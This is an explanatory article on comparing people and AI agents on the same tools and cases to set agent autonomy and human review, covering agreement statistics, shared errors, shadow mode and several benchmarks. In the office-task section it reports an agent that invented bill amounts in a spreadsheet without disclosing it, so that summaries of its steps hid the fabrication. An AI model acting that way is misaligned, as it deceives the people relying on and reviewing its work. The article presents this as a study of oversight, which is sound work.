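# Comparing People and AI Agents on the Same Tools as a Basis for Oversight

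## What the comparison is and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to do tasks such as looking up records, filling in forms and issuing payments. An organisation that wants an agent to take over work from people can give a person and the agent the same cases, instructions and tools, then compare their decisions case by case. Companies, hospitals and researchers make these comparisons to decide how much an agent may do alone and how much of its work a person should check. They borrow the statistics from medicine and psychology, where researchers have long measured how often two doctors or observers agree.

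*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an imaginary shop. In one case, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, and she wants whichever saves her more. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the correct result is a return of the bottle and nothing else. The case needs three tools, one to look up the order, one to record a return and one to record an exchange.

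Yao and colleagues tested only agents, but a shop could give a clerk the same request. The policy text and the three tools would form a shared interface, meaning a set of tools, actions and instructions that a person and an agent both use for the same task. The request would be a matched case, meaning a case that both decide from the same starting information. The clerks' measured performance over a few hundred such requests would be the human baseline against which the shop compares the agent.

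### What has to match

The person and the agent first need the same instructions, which is harder to arrange than it looks. For example, a clerk may know that the manager waives the one-exchange rule for regular customers, an exception the agent has not been told about.

Tools affect how work is done. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents write small programs where people click through menus, and that the agents' steps matched those of people who also used programs 27.8% more closely than those of people who used other tools. If a clerk has a search box and an agent has direct access to the database, a gap between their results may come from the tools alone.

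To give people and models the same information, the organisers sometimes have to choose people who know less about the project. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement about research plans, recruited thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who had never worked on the projects and gave them the same project record that the models received. They chose the right plan in 182 of 248 cases, or 73.4%. Someone from the original team might well have done better, but partly by remembering the project.

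Time is easy to equalise. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build a working AI agent for a business, two people attempted each task under a soft four-hour limit, with the same development environment and scoring as the agent. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that people and agents given equal hours may still have unequal resources, so a fair account also includes computing, tool licences, the number of workers and the human attention that a workflow uses.

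Stakes are the hardest to match. A clerk who refunds real money answers for mistakes, and a clerk in a test does not.

Another difficulty is that the people in the baseline may also be using AI. The *AppSci-Bench* participants could use a coding assistant, and the *SciΠvot* newcomers could ask an assistant to explain the record. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of people working with and without AI. The specialists said that control groups can easily get access to the AI they are supposed to do without, and that models change during a study. A baseline with these problems can still be useful if readers are told about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited,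 how much time they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

### Controlled tests, replays and shadow mode

In a controlled test, the organisers prepare the cases and know, or think they know, the right answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026) is a controlled test for insurance claims, with 3,780 claim files and fixed rules. Models and claims experts follow the same steps. They judge each rule, then the larger questions of eligibility, cause and coverage, and then decide whether to pay and how much. Four experts, who did not see the reference answers, decided 96.8% of payouts correctly on a sample of about a tenth of the case families. Six models scored between 74% and 80% on the full set. In a controlled test, unlike in live work, the organisers can also change one fact in a file and nothing else, and see whether the decision changes as it should.

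A replay runs a new decider on logged cases from real work. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, replayed decisions from a scheduling service for home-care agencies, where a model answers yes or no for each caregiver who might fill a shift. Wang gave a smaller, cheaper model the same prompts and compared its answers with the logged ones. Replay takes little work and uses real cases, but it doesn't work when a different decision would have changed what came next. For example, a log of a clerk's chat with a customer doesn't contain the customer's answer to a question that only the agent would have asked. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make the same distinction for review policies. Saved runs are enough to test a policy if the reviewer only accepts or rejects a finished result. If the reviewer steps in midway, someone has to run the agent again or simulate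 the rest.

Shadow mode means running an agent on live cases while only the human's decision takes effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends it before any increase in autonomy because it reveals missing data, false escalations and employees' unrecorded correction work. Hospitals also use shadow mode. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of software that flags abnormal chest X-rays, neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the software's output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* puts shadow mode between tests on old data and live use, since only live cases have the true mix of patients and image quality.

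In shadow mode, the human's work has real stakes, and the cases arrive as they will after launch. But shadow mode cannot show how the AI affects the people doing the work. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that shadow mode can measure accuracy and technical reliability but cannot directly establish that pathologists save time, since they never see the AI's output.

### What the comparison decides

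The most obvious use of the comparison is to decide whether the agent may only suggest actions, act after approval, or act alone. Accuracy alone does not settle this. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering system that could technically work with more autonomy but only makes recommendations, because nobody can check its output against an independent ground truth or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

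Another use is to decide what a person reviews. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In each audit, the agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a review policy decides which verdicts go to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy with human help required review of 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer could not have predicted that difference from the accuracy scores, because it depends on how well the policy can pick out the wrong verdicts.

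The comparison also helps organisations decide whom to trust as the reviewer, which is the question they are most likely to skip. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check their agents' output. A matched comparison can also measure how well those people perform, provided someone scores their work.

### A thousand cases, right and wrong

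Scoring needs a reference standard, which is whatever the scorers treat as the correct answer. It may be a later laboratory result, a panel's verdict, a written solution or the human's own decision. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that scorers assume the reference is 100% accurate, so they count every disagreement as an error by the method under test. Few references are that accurate. Even the written solutions in *τ-bench* contain errors, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese successor, reports that after revision the test still includes tasks that nobody can solve or that have more than one right outcome. Later events do not always provide a better reference, because some outcomes are never known. When a court detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns what would have happened after release.

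Suppose a clerk and an agent each approve or refuse the same 1,000 refunds, and an auditor who makes no mistakes later marks every decision. The clerk is wrong on 8% and the agent on 5%. If their errors are independent, meaning the agent is as likely to be wrong on the cases the clerk got wrong as on any others, they should both be wrong on about 4 cases (8% of 5% of 1,000).

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
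|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Clerk wrong | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

In a yes-or-no task, the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 46 + 76 = 122 cases. A shop without the auditor sees only these disagreements. If it uses the clerk's decisions as the reference standard, it concludes that the agent is wrong 12.2% of the time. The agent's true error rate is 5%, and it was right in 76 of the 122 disagreements. The 4 cases in the bottom corner are shared errors, which the comparison misses because the clerk and the agent gave the same wrong answer.

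Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because the clerk and the agent read the same policy and a badly drafted clause can mislead both. If their error rates stay at 8% and 5% but both are wrong on the same 30 cases, then only the clerk is wrong on 50 cases and only the agent on 20, so disagreements fall to 70. The agreement rate, the share of matched cases on which the two decide alike, rises from 87.8% to 93%, although neither has become more accurate. The number of hidden errors, cases where both are wrong, rises from 4 to 30.

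The general rule is short. With $h$ human errors, $a$ agent errors and $s$ shared errors, the number of disagreements is

$$D = h + a - 2s$$

so every additional shared error removes two disagreements.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Agent's apparent error rate | Agent errors that a review of all disagreements would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122 | 12.2% | 46 of 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 7.0% | 20 of 50 |
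| 50 | 30 | 3.0% | 0 of 50 |

In the last row the agent looks better than it is. This happens when the shared errors exceed half of the human's errors, here 40. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern for imperfect references in general, where independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is and strongly correlated errors can make it look better.

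Some proposed rules for granting autonomy have this flaw. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) sets out a shadow phase in which the person decides without seeing the AI's answer, which is sound practice. It then marks every disagreement as a task that needs a human, and its coefficient is the share of tasks that remain. For the clerk and the agent, the coefficient would rise from 0.878 with 4 shared errors to 0.93 with 30 and 0.97 with 50, so the agent would gain autonomy by copying the clerk's mistakes.

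Shared errors on this scale do occur. In Wang's replay, the small model and the logged decisions differed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77, plus a sample of the cases on which the two agreed, without knowing which answer came from which model. The scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the logged decision 29 times. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, Wang estimated that the logged decisions were 86.6% accurate and the small model 88.8%. These figures imply that both were wrong on roughly 70 of the cases where they agreed, nearly as many as the cases in dispute. The replay compared two models, one of which had learned from the other's decisions, and relied on one scheduler's opinion, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Still, reviewing only the disagreements would have missed these shared errors. *When evaluation becomes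 intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling agreed cases wherever disagreement triggers a review. That advice could be extended to breast screening programmes that send disputed mammograms to a third reader.

### Rare actions and Cohen's kappa

Agreement rates also mislead when the action that matters is rare. Suppose the clerk and the agent each flag 5% of refund requests as possible fraud and agree on 94% of all requests. Out of 1,000 requests, each flags 50, but only 20 of these overlap. An agent that never flagged anything would agree with the clerk more often, on 95% of requests.

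Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the fraud example, both would flag a request by chance in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and pass it in 0.95 × 0.95, so $p_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, compared with 0 for the agent that never flags anything.

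*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a share of copied answers. When two deciders say yes equally often, kappa equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce their level of agreement, with the rest drawn at random at the same rate of yes answers. In that case, an agent with a kappa of 0.37 agrees with the clerk as often as if it copied the clerk on 37% of requests and answered the others at random.

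Published results show that raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared where product recommendations failed in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The classifications matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases, but kappa was only 0.29 because nearly all failures fell into one category and chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) has a smaller example that is closer to oversight. People and a committee of three language models looked for policy violations in 30 agent runs. The people found 5 violations, and the committee found 1 of those. The two agreed on 24 of the 30 runs, but kappa was 0.14.

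*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reviews the criticism that kappa's formula treats people as if they were always guessing. Kappa gives two experts little credit for correctly seeing that nearly every request is honest, and it tends to understate their agreement on the rare category. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 cases, so a kappa from 30 runs is a rough indication at best.

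Printing the full two-by-two table avoids most of the argument over which agreement statistic to report. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 medical notes, 5 of them unsafe, and two AI judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 notes. One judge misses all 5 unsafe notes, while the other catches all 5 and raises 5 false alarms. Kappa distinguishes the two judges (0 against about 0.64), but a hospital needs to know how many unsafe notes each one misses, which the table shows directly.

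Researchers can also apply the formula to whether each decider was right, rather than to the answers themselves. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this measure as error consistency, which requires both deciders to see exactly the same cases. For the 1,000 refunds, it is 0 when the errors are independent and about 0.43 when 30 are shared. A low value is better when choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer who makes errors on the same cases as the agent adds little. In the 2020 experiments, image-recognition networks shared errors with one another more than people did with other people. On two of the image sets, the errors of networks and people overlapped barely more than expected by chance. These results supported having a person, rather than a second network, review the first network's answers. Those networks are long out of date, and new measurements are needed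 to tell whether the argument holds for a language model that has learned from human writing.

### Two people also disagree

The disagreement rate between clerk and agent is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clerks disagree with each other. Two clerks who each err independently on 8% of cases would disagree on 14.7%, so a rate of 12.2% between clerk and agent is not alarming by itself.

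How often experts disagree varies widely with the task. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked whole pieces of professional work and agreed with one another 71% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked work against detailed pass-or-fail criteria and agreed on 99.8%, while the automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%. The *GDPval* grader disagreed with experts only about a sixth more often than they disagreed with each other. The *MKA* grader, despite its much higher score, disagreed with experts about nineteen times as often as they disagreed with each other.

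Agreement between one pair of people is an unreliable baseline for judging an AI. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured error consistency among ten people who judged the same images. The average over all 45 pairs was 0.489, but single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a model at 0.4 could look very human or not human at all, depending on the pair used for comparison. Agreement varied less among the claims experts in *InsClaimBench*, whose two pairs had kappas of 0.82 and 0.81, probably because they were applying written rules. To avoid relying on one pair, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for several clinicians who rate the same cases independently, without seeing the AI's rating or each other's. They also distinguish disagreements that have one right answer from those that may not. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care has one right answer, which another judge or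 panel can settle in a step known as adjudication. Whether a note is complete enough may not have one, so scorers should record the disagreement and check whether the AI falls within the human range.

Agents can also give different answers to the same prompt. When Wang reran the production model on 150 of its own logged prompts, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. A comparison based on a single run per case would have counted much of that noise as a difference of judgement.

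Formal statistical tests can compare a model with human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted rater better matches the others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate every case. It draws, say, three human ratings per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the panel still agrees about as well as before. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than a tenth. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 cases were often enough to reach a result.

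A pass means that the model's answers are similar to people's. Omar and colleagues designed the test for tasks in which human judgement defines the right answer, so there is no further standard to meet. But a refund policy has a correct reading regardless of what the clerks think. If every clerk in the shop misreads the same clause, an agent that misreads it too will pass, and an agent that reads it correctly may fail.

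## Document search and office work with shared tools

Questions about a document's contents have right answers that don't depend on the opinions of the people being compared. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people and agents on questions about 800 PDF files, including tax filings, arrest reports, menus and yearbooks. Professional annotators wrote 2,250 questions and marked the pages that hold each answer. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers the whole period, so the searcher has to find two and add up the figures.

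People and agents answered the same 500 test questions with the same keyword search engine, which covers all 18,619 pages and accepts exact phrases, wildcards and operators such as AND and NOT. People used it through a web page that logged every query and page view with its time. Agents sent their queries directly, received images of the five best-matching pages, and had to answer within ten steps. The interface was not fully shared, because a person who found the right document could page through it, while an agent saw only the pages its searches returned.

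### Equal accuracy on different questions

The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tied with people at 82.2%.

| | All questions | Evidence on several pages of one document | Evidence in several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 60.1% | 74.0% |

People did much better than the agents when the evidence was on several pages of one document. Turning the pages also helps most in these cases, so some of the gap may come from the interface.

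The tie depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They ran 16 models on all 2,250 questions and reserved a fifth of the test for those that at most a tenth of the models could solve. They did no such screening for questions that people find hard. The test is therefore harder for models than a random sample would be, and the agent might have outscored people on such a sample. The models also date from 2025.

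Although their scores were equal, people and the Gemini agent often succeeded on different questions. People alone were right on 54 and the agent alone on 53. People failed 86 questions in all, which implies roughly this table:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 360 | 54 | 414 |
| Person wrong | 53 | 33 | 86 |
| Total | 413 | 87 | 500 |

If the errors were independent, both would have failed about 15 questions, so 33 is more overlap than chance would produce, but still modest. Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer was right, was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. But there was only one human result per question, so nobody knows how often two people would have succeeded on different questions. If people mostly fail through lapses of attention, two people's errors might overlap just as little.

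The researchers suggest that a person and an agent together could do better than either alone. At least one of them was right on 467 questions, or 93.4%, but to reach that score a reviewer would have to pick the right answer in all 107 disputed cases. A reviewer who chose at random would score 82.7%, hardly better than the person or the agent alone. The pages that each side cites should make the choice easier. People answered 99.4% of questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right pages.

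Comparing the answers would also reveal some of the 33 joint failures, because these questions have open answers and two wrong answers can differ, unlike in a yes-or-no task. When every model and every person had failed a question, the researchers checked the reference answer for errors. As a result, they replaced fewer than 1% of the questions and extended the accepted answers for fewer than 5%.

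### What the search logs reveal

The researchers used the cited pages to tell whether a wrong answer came from missing the right document or from misreading it. In 64% of the questions that only people failed, they misread a page they had found. One person, asked which trousers a dress code did not allow, listed the permitted ones. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a court case instead of the largest. Of the agent's own failures, 43% came from missing the right document and another 43% from misreading the right page.

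These errors need different remedies. A second reader of the same page could catch many of the human errors. An agent might do this well, since at least 70% of models solved 24 of the 86 questions that people failed. A reviewer of the agent's work first has to check that the agent found the right document.

The logs also show how much searching each answer took. A person's first query found the right document about 80% of the time, and Gemini's about 70%. After one search, people had answered about half of the questions correctly and Gemini only about 12%. Gemini caught up only when the limit was nine steps. With a limit of three, it would have ranked below people and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the final ranking depends on the step limit the organisers chose.

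The gap between 50% and 12% probably exaggerates the difference in search skill. Six models scored between 9% and 15% by guessing without seeing any documents, so Gemini's 12% is no better than guessing, even though Gemini had already found the right document for most questions. An agent that runs a second search before answering gets no credit at step one, even if it already has the page it needs, while a person's single search may include several minutes of turning pages. The share of first queries that find the right document is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on what the searcher does next.

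A long search can be a warning sign for a reviewer. To measure this, the researchers sort the answers from fewest steps to most and keep a running total:

$$D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (y_j - \bar{y})$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest values of $D_k$. For example, suppose an agent answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, with 90% on the half that took the fewest steps and 70% on the other half. $D_k$ climbs to 25 and falls back to 0, so the statistic is 25. People scored 14.6, not far above the 11 or so expected by chance. The Gemini agent scored 25.8 and GPT-5 scored 52.6.

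The researchers regard a high value as a fault, because the agent spends its effort on questions that it then gets wrong. But a high value can help an overseer find errors. In the example, checking only the half of the questions with the most steps would catch 75 of the 100 errors. The number of searches is much less useful to a reviewer when people do the work.

Reviewers can also use logs to question correct answers. GPT-5 answered 15.2% of the test questions correctly without any documents, partly by luck on yes-or-no questions and partly because it had learned facts from public files during training. It would not have that prior knowledge of a company's private files. If the log shows that an agent never opened a relevant page, a reviewer should not count its correct answer as evidence that it can search.

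### Office tasks with any software

The document study required everyone to use one search engine, but *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, let people use whatever software they liked. It hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three for each of 16 tasks, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a logo. The same tasks were given to four agent set-ups, which were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source system OpenHands with two different models. All four could click and type on a screen, but they used code in 93.8% of cases, even for design work. When asked for a company web page, one OpenHands agent used code to draw it as an image, and the other wrote HTML.

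Raw logs are of little use for comparing such different ways of working. People averaged 981 actions per task and agents 34, but a single agent action could type an entire file. The researchers therefore had a language model group the actions into steps, each with a stated goal, and matched the steps of different workers. People and agents shared 74.6% of their steps, compared with 83.5% for pairs of people.

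One level further down, the overlap was 34.9% between agents and people who also wrote programs, and 7.1% between agents and people who did not. Two people using different software might also share few of these smaller steps.

Grouping an agent's actions into steps can hide fabricated data, which an overseer especially needs to catch. In one task, an agent could not read images of bills, so it entered plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without disclosing that it had made them up. The researchers found that step labels in such cases often just repeated the user's instruction, such as extracting data from the receipts, even though the agent had invented the entries. A reviewer who reads only the finished spreadsheet and the list of steps would miss the fabrication. With commercial products, even the raw actions may be unavailable. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers had to infer many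 actions from the reasoning and screenshots the products displayed.

Results were easier to compare than steps. Programs ran several checks on each task, such as whether a file held the right numbers, and these checks work however the worker produced the file. On average, people scored 84.6% and agents 47.3%. The gap was widest in engineering, at 91.7% against 25.0%, and narrower in writing, at 94.4% against 64.6%. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. These agents date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but comparing steps is still difficult.

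Giving people and agents the same software is enough to compare their results, but their steps are comparable only when the tools leave few ways of doing the work. People and agents enter search queries in much the same way, and the engine returns the same pages to both. The steps in cleaning a spreadsheet are harder to compare, because one worker may edit cells while another runs a short program. An organiser could bar people from their usual software to make the steps more similar, but this can weaken the human baseline. The same problem arises when physicians use a diagnostic agent's own interface.

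Checking the work between stages is a workable compromise. In one data-analysis task, Manus could not find the files. When a person fetched them, the agent produced a correct result and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. A manager could learn from such a trial which stage to leave to people, without matching every click to a line of code. This was one demonstration, though, so a manager would want to repeat it on many cases.

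### How good the human side usually is

An average over all 48 workers in the office study combines people who did the work themselves with people who supervised an AI. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. Most workers who used AI did so for a single step, and their work still looked much like that of people without it. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another, but workers who handed the whole task to AI shared only 40.3% of their steps with them. Workers who handed over the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output, and were 17.7% slower than people who worked without AI.

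Such problems are common. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist based on the measurement literature to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They argue that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often describe models as superhuman. According to the paper's plain-language summary, baselines often include too few people or use tasks that look the same for people and models but are really different.

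Wei and colleagues recommend ways to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They advise researchers to borrow the methods that psychologists, economists and political scientists use to compare groups of people, and to publish enough detail for readers to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* contains similar reporting rules. Developers should list the resources that participants could use and justify using a different summary statistic for people than for the model, such as comparing the best person's score with a model's average. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

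*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) compares agents with a human baseline of one person and one run. The agents manage a simulated vending machine. They start with $500, pay $2 a day, order stock by email, set prices, and try to end with as much money and stock as they can. The person had no prior knowledge of the task and worked for five hours through a chat interface, choosing from the same tools as the agents.

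| | Runs | Average final worth | Worst final worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Person | 1 | $844.05 | $844.05 |

The person ranks third on average net worth and first on net worth in the worst run. But the person played only once and each model played five times, and the worst of five runs will tend to be lower than a single run even if the person and the model are equally good, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge. They still expect people to vary much less than the models, all of which had runs that ended in bankruptcy. The participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely, however often they played. These expectations may well be right, but one run can't show how much results vary, and the participant's own estimate is weak evidence.

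The runs also differed in length. The person was still selling when the five hours ended, after 67 simulated days, while the models could continue for up to 2,000 messages. The person gained about $5.10 per simulated day, while o3-mini's average gain comes to about $4.70 a day, even counting only the 86 days before its sales stopped. The person therefore earned money faster than o3-mini, which ranks higher in the table, but much more slowly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are from February 2025, and newer models may do far better, but they would still be compared with the same poor human baseline.

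*AppSci-Bench* has two human attempts per task, which at least shows how far people can differ. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the agent's score is the average of three successful attempts with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Agent to be built | Two people | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice review | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
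| Presentation slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The participants' coding assistant also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the test compares the model alone with the model plus a person, and both sides may share the model's errors. Judging by the logs, the people seem to have helped by questioning the simulated customer more thoroughly. They drew out 83% of the requirements that the customer would reveal only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. People kept returning to the customer with questions as they worked, while agents tended to ask first and then build. However, uncovering the requirements did not guarantee a good result, since both people who worked on compliance review uncovered every one and scored 0.43 and 0.66.

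### What one or two people can show

A single success proves that a task is possible with the tools provided. Both people scored 0.99 on invoice review, so an impossible task or a broken scorer can't explain the agent's 0.72. The vending-machine run shows that a newcomer can make a profit from the instructions alone. Failure is harder to interpret. The two people who tried bank customer service scored 0.09 and 0.21, perhaps because the task is very hard, the instructions are unclear, or they were poorly suited to it.

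Scores from one or two people cannot show what is typical. For the records of customer calls, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average human score runs from about −1.2 to 2.4, although scores can only range from 0 to 1. For invoice review, where both scores were 0.99, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, even though two people are too few to rule out variation.

Nor does it mean much for an agent to beat such a baseline. Suppose the agent is no better or worse than another person drawn at random from the same pool. Leaving ties aside, the chance that it beats all $n$ people in the baseline is

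$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Another person drawn from the same population has a one in two chance of outscoring everyone in a baseline of one person, and a one in three chance with a baseline of two. The baseline needs 19 people before that chance falls to 5%. In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent scored above both people on one task, between them on three, and level with or below the lower score on three. A third person would probably produce about the same pattern.

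The averages across all seven tasks, 0.58 for the people and 0.54 for the agent, measure overall ability better than any single row of the table. Pooling tasks also helps in the office study, where three people per task are too few to rank anyone on a given task. With 48 people in total, a few unusually good workers are unlikely to explain the people's overall lead of 84.6% to 47.3%.

Asking more questions does not make up for testing too few people. The document study gives a margin of about 2 percentage points for its human score. This margin reflects the number of questions and the reliability of the scoring, but not how much searchers differ from one another. If one person answered 500 questions, the score would be precise for that person but might not hold for others.

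The number of people a baseline needs therefore depends on the claim. Claiming that an agent is better than people at document search requires a broad sample of searchers. A company that wants to know whether an agent does as well as its own five clerks can test all five. Because it isn't generalising to a wider group, it needs only enough cases per clerk to tell skill from luck.

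## Physicians using a diagnostic agent's own interface

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft had physicians and an AI agent work through difficult medical cases on the same system. They built the test from 304 teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The agent's accuracy was about four times the physicians'. Critics replied that the physicians had to work without the books, colleagues and specialists they normally rely on.

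### How a case unfolds

Each case opens with a vignette of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, that have not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The physician or agent can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so a participant has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the file. In pilot studies it had replied that such results were not available, from which participants could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's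 replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

The system also keeps a running total of costs. It counts each round of questions as a $300 visit and prices tests from a large US health system's 2023 list. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The agent asked about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The same language model without the agent's extra instructions suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431.

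Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would then stay largely the same. To check the judge, Microsoft's physicians independently graded 56 of the agent's diagnoses and 56 of the human participants'. Cohen's kappa between these physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the agent's diagnoses and 0.87 for the participants'. The physicians and the judge disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge's grade was too strict. So few grading errors can't explain much of the gap in the results.

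| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Agent system, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Agent system, standard version | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Agent system, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The agent system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. For example, one argues against the leading diagnosis and another looks for cheaper tests. The model in the table is o3, which already scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from the model itself, and the five roles mainly lowered the cost of diagnosis.

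The human baseline is larger than in most agent tests. The 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases, and the best of them scored 41%. An agent no better than another physician from the same pool would outscore all 21 only about once in 22 tries. The agent's scores cover all 304 cases, but agents tended to do better on the newest 56, so the difference in cases did not favour the agent. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which leaves the physicians' working conditions as the one to consider.

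### How identical conditions can be unfair

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. New Savanna (2025) reproduces posts by Dominic Ng, a doctor who called the comparison "rigged" because the physicians could not look up symptoms, consult colleagues or use medical databases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the physicians were all generalists and could not refer to specialists.

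The researchers imposed the ban because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, not a language model's. These are good reasons if the question is what physicians can work out from memory.

But the same ban on search engines puts physicians at a greater disadvantage than a language model. The model can still use the large amount of medical literature it learned in training, while physicians normally look up much of that knowledge when a case calls for it.

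The permitted actions also exclude referral. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, who would order the advanced tests. In this test, the family doctor has to name the cancer to pass. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor can be expected to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team.

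The agent's developers also had more opportunity to adapt to the interface than the physicians did. They could adjust the agent on 248 older cases, and one of its five roles checks that the names of tests are valid. The physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they could not find out how specific a diagnosis had to be for the judge to mark it correct. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since o3 with a minimal prompt did nearly as well as the agent. Pace may have mattered more. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

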